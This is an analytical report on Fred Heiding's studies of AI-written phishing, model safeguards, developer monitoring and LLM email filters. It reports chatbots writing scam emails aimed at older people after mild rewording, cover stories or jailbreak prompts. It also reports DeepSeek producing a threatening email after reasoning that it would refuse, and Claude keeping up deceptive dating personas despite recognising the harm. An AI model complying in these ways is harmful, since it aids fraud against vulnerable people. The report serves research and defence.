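# Fred Heiding's policy arguments on AI-enabled phishing and model safeguards

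## Who Heiding is, and his claim that AI makes targeted fraud cheap

Fred Heiding is a computer security researcher who measures how well AI systems can deceive people by email and uses the results to argue for what AI developers, employers and governments should do. He took his doctorate in computer science at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, spent the last two years of it as a visiting scholar at Harvard, and stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow at the Belfer Center, the Harvard Kennedy School's international security institute. At Harvard he worked with Bruce Schneier, a well-known security technologist who co-wrote both of his phishing studies. According to *Dr Fred Heiding*, a profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where he is also a fellow, he now heads Menlo Park Intelligence and does research at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. According to the Belfer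 Center's *Fred Heiding* page, he has briefed House and Senate staff on AI-powered cyberattacks and made the news in early 2022 for hacking the King of Sweden.

Heiding has presented his case to several audiences. He published his experiments in two academic journals, IEEE Access in 2024 and Expert Systems With Applications in 2026. He summarized them for managers in the Harvard Business Review on 30 May 2024. In May 2025, he and Alex O'Neill, a fellow Belfer researcher, wrote an essay for policy readers in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security. He has also posted summaries on online forums, appeared on podcasts, including Redefining CyberSecurity's *How AI-Enhanced Phishing Changes the Economic Dynamics of Phishing Attacks*, and spoken at the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON, which he lists on the World Economic Forum's *Fred Heiding* page. The source of a figure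 matters because some figures are larger in the magazines than in the journals.

Phishing is sending a message that poses as legitimate to get the recipient to click a link, give up data or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, using facts such as their employer or current project. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system trained on text to write and analyse language. Developers give these models safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring meant to keep a model from helping with harm, but Heiding's team got past them with little trouble.

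### The trade-off that AI is supposed to end

Heiding's policy case rests on the premise that AI makes targeted fraud cheap. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) wrote that attackers before LLMs had two options, "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". Mass mail costs almost nothing per recipient but fools few people. Spear phishing fools many, but somebody has to research each target and write each message. They argued that if a model can do both jobs, a personalised attack costs no more than a generic one, so attackers no longer have to choose between low cost and effectiveness.

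A year later, *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (O'Neill and Heiding, 2025) made the same claim about all kinds of attackers, from ransomware gangs to North Korean spies. Heiding told The Debrief, a news site, that technology rarely improves quality and cuts cost at once.

As long as targeted fraud takes half an hour of skilled work per victim, it mostly threatens people who justify that effort, such as executives, officials and staff with access to money. If AI does the work instead, anyone with a public web page becomes worth a tailored email. Advice and rules designed for a small group of valuable targets would then leave out many of the people at risk.

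The saving varies by publication. The 2024 article puts the reduction in phishing costs at more than 95%, and the Lawfare essay puts the reduction in spear phishing costs at up to 99% at scale. The 2026 journal paper measured a 92% reduction in working time for a version in which a human still checks each email.

### Two experiments on university volunteers

For the first experiment, reported in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities. The volunteers answered questions about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read, and the researchers used the answers to tailor the emails. The researchers did not tell the volunteers that the emails would be phishing.

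One group got generic phishing emails. A second got emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A third got emails that human experts wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message look credible and relevant to its reader. The last group got emails that combined GPT-4 with those rules. The team measured the click-through rate, the share of recipients who opened the link. In the Harvard Business Review, the team reported rates of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the expert-written emails and 62% for the combination. These figures are the midpoints of the ranges in the journal paper, which are 30–44%, 69–79% and 43–81%. The journal paper also gives a range of 19–28% for the generic emails.

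The same article opens with the claim that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated" phishing, about as many as fall for expert work. No automated group came near 60%. The closest match is the 62% for the combined emails, which the article classes as semi-automated because experts checked them. GPT-4 on its own did half as well as the experts. The data in May 2024 supported a weaker claim, that a model working with an expert's rules does roughly as well as the expert in less time. Even that claim relies on a result that ranged from 43% to 81%.

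For the second experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for a named person, compiled a profile, wrote an email from it and recorded whether the person clicked. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to write the emails. Among 101 new volunteers, 12% clicked a generic email, 54% an expert's email, 54% a fully automated one and 56% an automated one that a human could correct. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% the tool found the wrong person.

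Each group had only about 25 members, however, so the 54% rate for the automated emails has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 71%. The interval for the generic emails is about 4% to 29%. These intervals do not overlap, so the finding that tailored AI emails outperform generic spam looks reliable. The finding that they perform as well as expert emails is much less certain. The experts' interval is nearly the same as the automated one, and both are wide enough that the true rates could differ by twenty points in either direction.

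The human benchmark also has a flaw. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting fault stretched the link over a large block of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The researchers reasonably say the difference may be noise, but it leaves the expert email's true click rate somewhere between 38% and 73%.

The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted emails, so an offer of a research project would have surprised them less. They had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easy for the tool to find the right person, whereas a criminal with only a list of addresses would start with less information.

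### What one email earns

The 2026 journal version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, turns the click-through rates into money. The model comes from the economics of crime: a person takes up phishing if it pays better than an ordinary job. In words, the profit on one email is

payoff × click-through rate × conversion rate − fixed costs − (hourly wage × hours spent)

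where the conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker. The wage is there because an hour spent on phishing is an hour not spent earning honestly.

The researchers used industry estimates to value each successful fraud at $136. With 53.8% of recipients clicking on the automated emails and 2.35% of clicks leading to a successful fraud, each email brings in about $1.72 on average. Fixed costs, mostly the fee for running the AI model, are $0.05 per email. A minute of the attacker's time costs another $0.04 at $2.25 an hour, the global average wage in the calculation. That leaves a profit of about $1.63 per email, or $98 an hour at one email a minute. A human expert earns slightly more per email but spends thirty minutes on each, so the hourly profit is about $1.20. If the attacker's time is instead valued at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the human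 expert earns $31 an hour less than an ordinary job would pay, while the AI user earns $66 more.

The team estimated that building the tool took 260 hours, worth $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's pay. At a gain of $1.63 per target, an attacker would have to target 9,878 people, roughly the staff of a large company, to recover that cost.

The weakest input is the conversion rate. Nobody has published a credible figure for phishing, so the researchers used marketing rates, which have a median of 2.35% across industries and range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. The break-even point is 45,860 targets at the lowest rate and 2,832 at the highest. Marketing is an imperfect comparison because people who click an advertisement know roughly what they will find, unlike phishing victims. Heiding and colleagues concede that the true rate could be above or below their range.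 They reply that AI does better than manual phishing at every rate they tried, and their own calculations support this.

They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high. The omission also exaggerates AI's advantage, because AI saves labour only before the click. If each successful fraud needs five more hours of work to persuade the victim and move the funds, the AI user's profit falls from $98 an hour to about $19, and the human expert's falls from $1.20 to about $0.80. The AI user still makes about 23 times as much per hour, down from about 80 times.

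The paper does not discuss a more serious problem. Its model assumes that a human expert spends thirty minutes writing a fresh email for every target, but in the experiment the experts wrote a single email about a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to their whole group. The model therefore combines the click-through rate of a shared email with the labour cost of individual ones. If the thirty minutes are spread over the 24 people who received the email, the same formula gives the expert about $80 an hour, not far below the machine's figure. The generic emails have the same problem. They lose money because the model counts fifteen minutes for each one, but no mass mailer spends fifteen minutes per recipient.

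The researchers answer part of this by arguing that a shared text works on a group as uniform as theirs, students and academics, but would fail on a mixed group, where someone would have to write a new version for each kind of reader. That is plausible, and if it is right, AI's advantage lies in large, varied lists of targets, but their experiment did not include such a list.

### Larger studies by other groups

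Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, a team led from TU Berlin, came closer in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They ran their experiment on about 7,700 employees of another German university, TU Braunschweig, including researchers, administrators and technicians. Starting with only email addresses, small models running on a single graphics card collected information about each person from the web and wrote the messages. Each message cost about $0.03 and took about 45 seconds.

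The click rate was 10.0% among staff who got an AI-written personal email and 3.9% for generic phishing. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes per target, five reading and two writing, had a 24.2% click rate in a sample of 100.

Only the first half of Heiding's finding held at scale. Personalised AI mail beat generic mail, but a person with a few minutes beat the AI by more than two to one. Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% click rate as a lower bound, since the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and commercial models would have written better profiles. However, part of the near-tripling over generic mail may come from differences between the recipients. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public presence on the web, while most of those who got generic mail had none. When the team sent generic mail to small groups of people with a public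 profile, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked.

When Heiding's formula is applied to these rates, with his payoff, costs and conversion rate, a 10% click-through rate earns the AI user about $14 an hour and the human who spends seven minutes about $4. Automation still earns roughly three times as much, but the tool recovers its cost only after some 69,000 targets instead of 9,900. The Berlin team describes LLMs as offering attackers a middle ground between indiscriminate mass mail and carefully prepared attacks, which fits the evidence better than the idea that the trade-off has gone. Attackers still have reason to pay for human work when they want one particular person, but they now have a better tool for finding a few victims among thousands.

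Two studies from Brigham Young University in Utah help to explain why personal detail works. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that a model had written with increasing amounts of information about their jobs. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails that used only their workplace, and in 43.0% of those that added a coworker's name and a shared project. They knew that every message was simulated phishing, so these stated intentions are weak evidence of how people treat real email. Their explanations are more useful. Correct details made a message credible, and wrong ones made it suspicious, as when an email told someone who does not write lesson plans to bring them along. This may help to explain an odd result from Braunschweig, where the people with the most public information clicked least,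 because the models paraphrased and drifted from the facts when given more material.

In the other Utah study, reported in the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), GPT-4's messages fooled people 28% of the time and cybersecurity students' messages 21%. Together with the other experiments, this suggests that whether AI performs as well as a human depends heavily on the human's skill. AI did better than students, as well as a single email that experts wrote for all targets, and worse than a specialist who researched each target. Students may be the fairest comparison for fraud in general, since few criminals are specialists in persuasion.

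### Whether crime has followed

If targeted fraud became this cheap in 2024, criminals should have taken full advantage of it. A reader of an online summary of the second experiment found it puzzling that they had not, though he or she thought the study confirmed a common intuition. Heiding replied that it was "just a matter of time" and hoped that defenders would use their head start. He gave no date, so his prediction is hard to disprove.

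His published evidence on crime is weak for this purpose. O'Neill and Heiding cite phishing reports to the FBI, which rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also cite a February 2024 joint advisory in which Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers from four countries were trying out LLMs, and described these moves as early-stage and incremental.

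Better figures are now available because the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Older Americans lost nearly $8 billion to scammers that year, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*. The FBI recorded more than $350 million of that, between 4% and 5%, as AI-related. The share of losses was about the same for all ages. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports AI-related losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion, and 22,364 AI-related complaints out of just over a million.

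These totals probably miss a good deal. A complaint counts as AI-related only when it refers to AI, and the victim of a well-written email cannot tell whether AI wrote it. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI itself thinks the numbers could be too low. But much of the money has little to do with Heiding's experiments. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and AARP, the American association for older people, says the FBI's count includes cloned voices in fake family emergencies and deepfakes in investment schemes. Heiding also warned that AI would make fraud more convincing, but these scams do so by means other than a cheap, tailored email containing a link.

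The security company Intel 471 found only limited evidence of AI-driven tools in underground markets, though it says generative AI has improved the wording of phishing emails. A $16,120 tool has to compete with the ready-made phishing services that Intel 471 says most criminals still rent.

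## Why he says safeguards cannot stop phishing

Heiding argues that refusals cannot stop criminals from using models like ChatGPT or Claude to write phishing emails. He says today's safeguards are weak, which developers could in principle fix. He also argues that no fix would fully solve the problem, because a good phishing email may contain nothing that would give a model reason to refuse.

Heiding and colleagues make this argument briefly in the 2026 journal paper. Laid out in premises, it runs:

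1. Models mostly refuse requests that openly ask for phishing.
2. A good phishing email and a legitimate email can have exactly the same text and differ only in the sender's intention.
3. A model that sees only the request often cannot know that intention.
4. A model that refused everything that could serve as phishing would also refuse a lot of ordinary business writing.

Refusals alone therefore cannot solve the problem, but other safeguards might still work, because monitoring can draw on more than a single request.

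The team encountered this problem while building the tool for the 101-person study. Most models refused open requests for phishing on ethical and legal grounds, but trivial rewording got past most of them. No model refused to research the targets. The team attributes this to safeguards being less effective when a model acts as an agent and uses tools such as a web browser on its own. Heiding's own premises suggest a simpler explanation, which is that this research resembles the ordinary work of recruiters and salespeople, who also look up a person's job and latest project.

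In a discussion of the study on LessWrong, an online forum, Heiding made the same point about advertising. He wrote that "the only real difference between sophisticated phishing and marketing can be the intention", and added that steps by AI companies to prevent phishing might restrict legitimate uses too much. The journal paper overstates the point by leaving out "can be" and stating flatly that intention is the only difference.

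The premise fits the emails in his university experiments well. A real professor could have sent the invitation to join a research project unchanged. The premise fits much less well when a message poses as a tax office or a bank. Hardly anyone except the tax office has an honest need to write a final demand in its name, so a model could refuse to write one without affecting ordinary business writing, though security trainers and novelists would lose something.

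### How often refusals held

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) measured how often models could be made to write scam messages aimed at older people. Simon Lermen is an independent researcher who also worked on the 101-person study. They tested six leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received ten requests in each of four categories, for a total of 240 interactions.

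Prompts in one category openly requested phishing messages. Those in another requested messages that a scammer could use but stated no criminal purpose. The other two categories used familiar kinds of jailbreak, which is wording designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies. It counted any reply containing a phishing message as a failure, even if the message was labelled as educational. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model stayed vague or gave advice on avoiding fraud instead.

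Claude and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time in at least one category, and several complied almost every time in some categories.

The gap between the two groups is more informative than the exact rates. Seven failures in a category of ten requests are compatible with a true failure rate from about 40% to 89%. The requests were also not independent, since the researchers wrote a few and had a Grok model produce variations.

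The researchers count compliance as a failure even in the category of requests that stated no criminal purpose, but by Heiding's own argument a model cannot tell those requests from honest ones. The test also included no legitimate requests, so a model that refused to write any email would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how much honest work a stricter model would block, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

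Reuters reporters, working with Heiding, had already tried similar requests by hand on six chatbots from the same developers. They published the results in September 2025 as *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Grok wrote a phishing email on request and offered to make it more urgent. The other five mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all five complied after mild coaxing or a simple cover story.

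The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email that would cheat older people out of their life savings, then wrote it when a reporter made the same request a few minutes later. Gemini turned down one reporter and helped another with a similar request on the same day. Reuters also found that Claude and Gemini kept refusing one set of requests that ChatGPT and Meta AI refused at first but then fulfilled.

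The reporters had little trouble with GPT-5, which did well in Heiding and Lermen's test. This is probably because a reporter can respond to a refusal and keep trying, while the test judged only one reply to each request. If so, the test understates what a persistent person can get from a model.

### Whether the problem is hidden intention

Heiding's summary for Reuters was "You can always bypass these things." His own results are evidence against the strongest reading of this, that no safeguard will ever hold and developers' efforts make no difference. The six developers' models responded very differently to the same 40 requests, probably because of differences in training and filtering. Users' hidden intentions cannot explain the variation, because all six developers face that problem.

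Safeguards also failed in several cases where the request made its harmful purpose clear. When a request to Meta AI gave defrauding people as its goal, the chatbot wrote one of the emails that Heiding later sent to volunteers. DeepSeek's chatbot concluded in its displayed reasoning that it would not write a phishing email, then wrote one that threatened the reader with the loss of Social Security benefits.

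Two former OpenAI employees gave Reuters a commercial explanation. Dave Willner, who led the company's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described three stages of defence, which are filters on the request, the model's own training, and filters on the reply. He called the defences against fraud "deeply imperfect" and said that companies balance refusing too much against refusing too little to stay competitive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, said that the company with the loosest policies has an advantage in attracting users. If they are right, some of the apparent technical limits on safeguards are actually the result of business decisions.

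Google said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards after hearing from Reuters, but would not describe the changes. Anthropic said phishing breaks its rules and users can lose their accounts for it. Meta called misuse "an industry-wide challenge" and said it keeps testing its models. OpenAI declined to comment on the results, but said it relies on several layers of safety, including investigators who cut off abusers. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

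Heiding and Lermen treat the differences between models as a weakness in itself, because an attacker can try several models and keep whichever works. One developer's safeguards therefore protect the public only to the extent that other developers are careful too. Refusals are least effective in open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run where the developer can't monitor them.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how this can happen, although it concerns propaganda rather than phishing. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The reports also described a wider operation that ran AI models on its own machines.

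However, three people who had escaped or left forced labour in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT, and one called it the AI tool that scammers use most. This suggests that some criminals use whatever tool is handiest, and that stricter safeguards on popular chatbots would inconvenience them.

### The trial with older volunteers

When a chatbot's safeguards fail, the phishing email it writes does harm only if it can fool someone. To test whether such emails could, Heiding and Reuters recruited 108 volunteers for a behavioural study about emails, through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The reporters picked the nine most persuasive messages from the dozens that five chatbots had written. Gemini's were left out because there were few volunteers. Heiding then sent each person between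 one and three of the nine messages.

Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked a link (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 18%). Their clicks represented about 4.5% of the 268 emails. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired doctor, could not tell Reuters why he had clicked on an offer of discounts he did not need. Eight of the twelve clicks were on emails generated by Meta AI, though Reuters warns that the trial was not designed to compare the chatbots.

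Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve as "compromised", which overstates what happened. The link led to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost money or gave up bank details.

The trial had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it shows that chatbot emails can work on older readers but not that AI made them work better. As a rough benchmark, Reuters reports that 5.8% of simulated phishing emails succeeded when clients of Proofpoint, a security company, sent them to their own employees. The trial's rate per email was slightly lower, at 4.5% (the 11% figure counts people), but office workers and retired volunteers differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

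Choosing the nine most convincing emails probably raised the click rate, as Reuters acknowledges. But people who know they are in a study about emails, and who receive several odd ones within days, may be warier than usual, which would lower it.

The nine emails were also templates that went to many people, so the trial adds no evidence for Heiding's claim about cheap spear phishing. It does show that when safeguards failed, chatbots produced text that was good enough to use.

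### Watching accounts as well as requests

Heiding's third premise is about a model that sees only the request, but a developer can see much more, including everything an account has asked for, who registered it and what other companies know about its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators who use this information to find and ban abusers, and publish reports on the cases.

Some of the clues lie outside the conversation, so a model reading one request would not have them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address that registered one of the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers an investigation of a Cambodia-based network that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

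In other cases, the conversations revealed fraud only when investigators read them together. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a fake dating service, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. Its staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and prepare daily reports, all of which an honest business might want. But the daily reports listed how much money to extract from each victim, and some users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Another network posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, and it most often used ChatGPT for translation. Refusing to translate would stop very little fraud and make the product useless to millions of people, as Heiding's fourth premise implies.

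The best evidence for his third premise comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a China-based studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps while telling customers that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and Anthropic says that no individual exchange revealed the deception or how it made money. The premise does not fully explain this case, however, because in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm and the model stayed in character anyway.

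The same report describes a phishing case that closely fits his premises. An Iranian user had Claude help build a phishing site and malicious software. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when individual tasks looked harmless.

That case is also some of the more recent evidence on how models handle such requests. Developers have released newer models since Heiding and Lermen's test, and Anthropic has phased out Claude Sonnet 4, so the 2025 failure rates should not be read as rates for current models. But a single user's requests cannot replace a repeat of the test, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable rather than typical.

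OpenAI has described its models' refusals more favourably. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering, told reporters in October 2025 that the models had refused whenever users became clearly malicious, according to Scripps News. He said that the abusers had gained some efficiency but no new abilities. His account is in tension with the Reuters tests of the month before, although he was speaking only about accounts that OpenAI had caught. It also does little to counter Heiding's argument, because Heiding already grants in his first premise that models tend to refuse clearly malicious requests.

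Anthropic also argues from intent when it discusses biology, where the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. There, it writes, "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". Its answer is to offer the most capable biological tools only to vetted users and to look at accounts and institutions as well as requests. Vetting may be workable for virologists, but it is hard to imagine vetting everyone who wants help with an email, so efforts against phishing have to rely mostly on monitoring.

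Monitoring usually catches abuse after the harm has begun, as in the case of the 25,000 people on the dating apps. Banned users can also come back, as in one of Anthropic's biology cases, where the operator of a banned service regained access within days. And because developers can report only the abuse they find, no one can tell from their reports how much they miss.

Scripps News also reported OpenAI's statistic that people use ChatGPT to identify scams three times more often than to create them. The same difficulty affects this figure, because OpenAI has to recognise scammers' requests to count them. If many of those requests look like routine translation, as they did in the Cambodian cases, the true ratio could be much less favourable.

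Heiding and Lermen welcome these efforts but think they vary too much between companies to be left voluntary, and they want governments to consider making them compulsory.

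## His case for AI-based detection, and his doubts about it

In 2024 Heiding mostly advised companies to prepare their employees for phishing that gets past the developers' safeguards. By 2026 he was urging companies to install AI filters, though he had also published some of the best arguments against relying on them.

### From training staff to filtering email

In a May 2024 Harvard Business Review article, Heiding and colleagues told managers to assess how exposed their company or division was, decide what protection was worth paying for, and compare their routines with a four-level scale. Companies at the lowest level don't train staff, those at the second train them occasionally, those at the third quarterly, and those at the top monthly, under a manager with at least five years' experience. The upper two levels also require that more than 75% and 85% of employees, respectively, be satisfied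 with the training, but no level sets a target for how many employees click links in phishing emails.

One reason to doubt training, according to the same article, is that "the human brain cannot be patched or updated as easily" as software. A year later, O'Neill and Heiding wanted regulators to consider stronger requirements for "evidence-based" training, alongside AI detection. In the February 2026 journal paper, Heiding and colleagues wrote that training is unlikely to protect organisations sufficiently, especially against AI-enhanced attacks, though they still hope LLMs can improve it by tailoring it to each person.

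They cite a trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees in the training groups saw a page of advice if they clicked, while those in the untrained group saw an error message. Trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often, a relative reduction of 9.5%. Employees who had just finished their annual security course did no better than those who were overdue for it.

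One reason is that most employees didn't read the advice through. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later phishing test, but that may be because careful people are more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid bad links.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Among untrained employees, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about vacation policy. If AI lets every attacker write emails as tempting as the second, the 1.7-point improvement from training won't offset the extra clicks. But the trial did not test AI-written spear phishing, so it only indirectly supports Heiding's prediction about future attacks.

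Basic precautions may still help. In August 2026, Martin Shelton, answering a reader in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, agreed that AI now plays a part in a significant share of phishing but wrote that the core defences still apply.

### The detection experiment

For the 2026 paper, Heiding's team tested whether LLMs could detect phishing emails. They collected 381 emails, 363 of them phishing. Their own tool had written 301 of the phishing emails, 51 for the volunteers in the earlier experiment and 250 for invented people. Another 53 were ordinary phishing emails from archives and a researcher's inbox, and human experts had written the other nine. The remaining 18 emails were legitimate and came from the researchers' inboxes.

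Two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, read each email's sender address, subject and text, and rated how likely it was to be suspicious on a scale from 0 to 100. The team counted a score of 50 or more as a detection. Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught about a quarter of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones.

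All ten of Claude's misses were ordinary phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. The headline figure is high partly because five-sixths of the phishing emails came from one tool, which used the same template for all of them. A company that mostly receives ordinary phishing should expect a rate closer to 81% (95% confidence interval roughly 69% to 89%).

The results can also be read more favourably, as a good argument for adding an LLM to existing spam filters, because Claude did best on the kind of email those filters let through. When the team was preparing its experiment on volunteers, commercial filters blocked several ordinary phishing emails but none of the AI-written ones.

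The wording of the researchers' question also made a large difference. In an early test for the 2024 article, models were more than twice as likely to catch phishing when asked whether anything about an email was suspicious as when asked what its intention was. The researchers compare this to people, who notice more when told to look for trouble. A simpler explanation may be that a good phishing email has a harmless apparent intention, for example to offer the reader a place on a research project, and a model that reports this has answered the question correctly. Asking about suspicion directs the model to details that don't fit, such as an odd sender address, which Claude often mentioned when explaining its scores.

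A leading question could also make a model flag more emails of every kind, and only tests on legitimate emails can show whether it does. The early test included four legitimate emails, and a follow-up included five. Heiding and colleagues conclude that asking about suspicion did not increase false positives (legitimate emails wrongly flagged as phishing), but they also report that a model from the French developer Mistral produced many when asked that way.

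The early test also found that a model could rate the same email anywhere from 40 to 80 when asked repeatedly. With a threshold of 50, the filter would sometimes block that email and sometimes deliver it. The researchers expected newer models to be more consistent.

### What the results mean for a real inbox

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 18 right, so zero errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 15% (a one-sided 95% bound). The overall accuracy of 97% is only slightly better than the 95% a filter would have scored by flagging every email.

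The uncertainty matters because most email is legitimate. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing. At Claude's rate, the filter would catch about 97 of the 100 phishing emails, but it could also flag anywhere from none to roughly 1,500 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. At the upper end, about one in sixteen flagged emails would be phishing. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, every detector's flags also became less reliable as the share of phishing fell from 5% to 0.05%.

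O'Neill and Heiding's claim that LLMs produce fewer false positives than people has little support. The 101-person experiment couldn't measure how often people mistake legitimate emails for phishing, because its volunteers received only phishing emails.

Newer studies have used many more legitimate emails and found that false positives are common. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, and measured accuracies of 95%, 94% and 88%. When they cut the phishing share to 10%, only 34% to 84% of flagged emails were phishing, depending on the model and its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English but 24.1% of the same emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

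Instructions made an even larger difference in a benchmark by Ron Litvak, an independent researcher. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) paired 11 models with 10 sets of standing instructions. One model missed under 1% of phishing emails with one set and 97% with another. The best combination caught 93.7% with a false positive rate of 3.8%, and Litvak judged only four of the 110 combinations attractive enough to deploy. The 3.8% understates the rate to expect in real use, because nearly all the legitimate emails in the benchmark had links that matched the sender's domain, and links in real emails often don't.

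In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.13, a model that returns a verdict and a confidence value instead of prose. It caught 98% of phishing emails and did better than three LLMs, but its results imply that it also flagged 38% of legitimate emails. The systems saw only details such as the sender, the subject and whether there was a link, so this was a poor test of models whose main strength is reading text.

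The table applies the rates from these studies to the same 10,000 emails.

| System and year of study | Phishing caught, of 100 | Good emails flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (tested 2024) | 97 | 0 to about 1,500 |
| GPT-4o (tested 2024) | 26 | about 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, best instructions (2025) | 100 | about 340 |
| Best of 110 combinations (2026) | 94 | about 380 |
| Jev 1.13 (2026) | 98 | about 3,800 |

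The studies used different emails, so the table can't be used to rank the systems, and the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 come from only 200 emails. Most of these models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better. Tests on websites gave similar results. According to *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), GPT and Gemini models caught 94% and 90% of phishing sites, respectively, and wrongly flagged 2.9% and 6.2% of legitimate ones.

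### Whether screening pays for itself

Heiding and colleagues argue that most LLMs probably already avert more losses than they cost to run. In their model, screening pays when

phishing share × detection rate × loss per phishing email > cost of screening one email

They calculate the loss per phishing email by multiplying the $136 payoff from their attack model by the click-through rate and the conversion rate. They put the cost of screening with Claude Opus, a larger Anthropic model, at $8.94 per 1,000 emails. At the low conversion rate of 0.6%, they calculate that this screening breaks even when 1.12% of emails are phishing.

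That figure appears to leave out the click-through rate, although their formula includes it. Dividing $0.00894 by 97.6% × $136 × 0.6% gives 1.12%, which is right only if everyone who receives a phishing email clicks. With the 53.8% click-through rate from their experiment, the break-even share rises to about 2.1%. At the medium conversion rate of 2.35%, it is about 0.5%. They estimate that roughly 1% of all email is phishing, so screening loses money at the 0.6% conversion rate but pays off at 2.35%.

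Even the second result depends on spear phishing being the norm. Only 11.5% of volunteers clicked on the generic email, and at that click rate the break-even share is about 2.5%. The calculation also combines 2025 prices with detection rates from 2024 models. For GPT-5, it implies a detection rate of about 60%, more than double GPT-4o's rate on the 381 emails.

A bigger omission is the cost of false positives. In the example of 10,000 emails, screening with Claude Opus costs about $89 and prevents about $167 in losses at the medium conversion rate and the higher click-through rate, a net gain of about $78. If an employee on the average American wage spends one minute on each wrongly flagged email, 135 such emails cancel out that gain. Screening therefore loses money above a false positive rate of about 1.4%, and the test on 18 emails was too small to show whether Claude's rate is above or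 below that.

Cheaper models would have limited benefit. Jev costs about 1.5 cents per 1,000 emails, but even free screening would stop being cost-effective at a false positive rate of about 2.9%.

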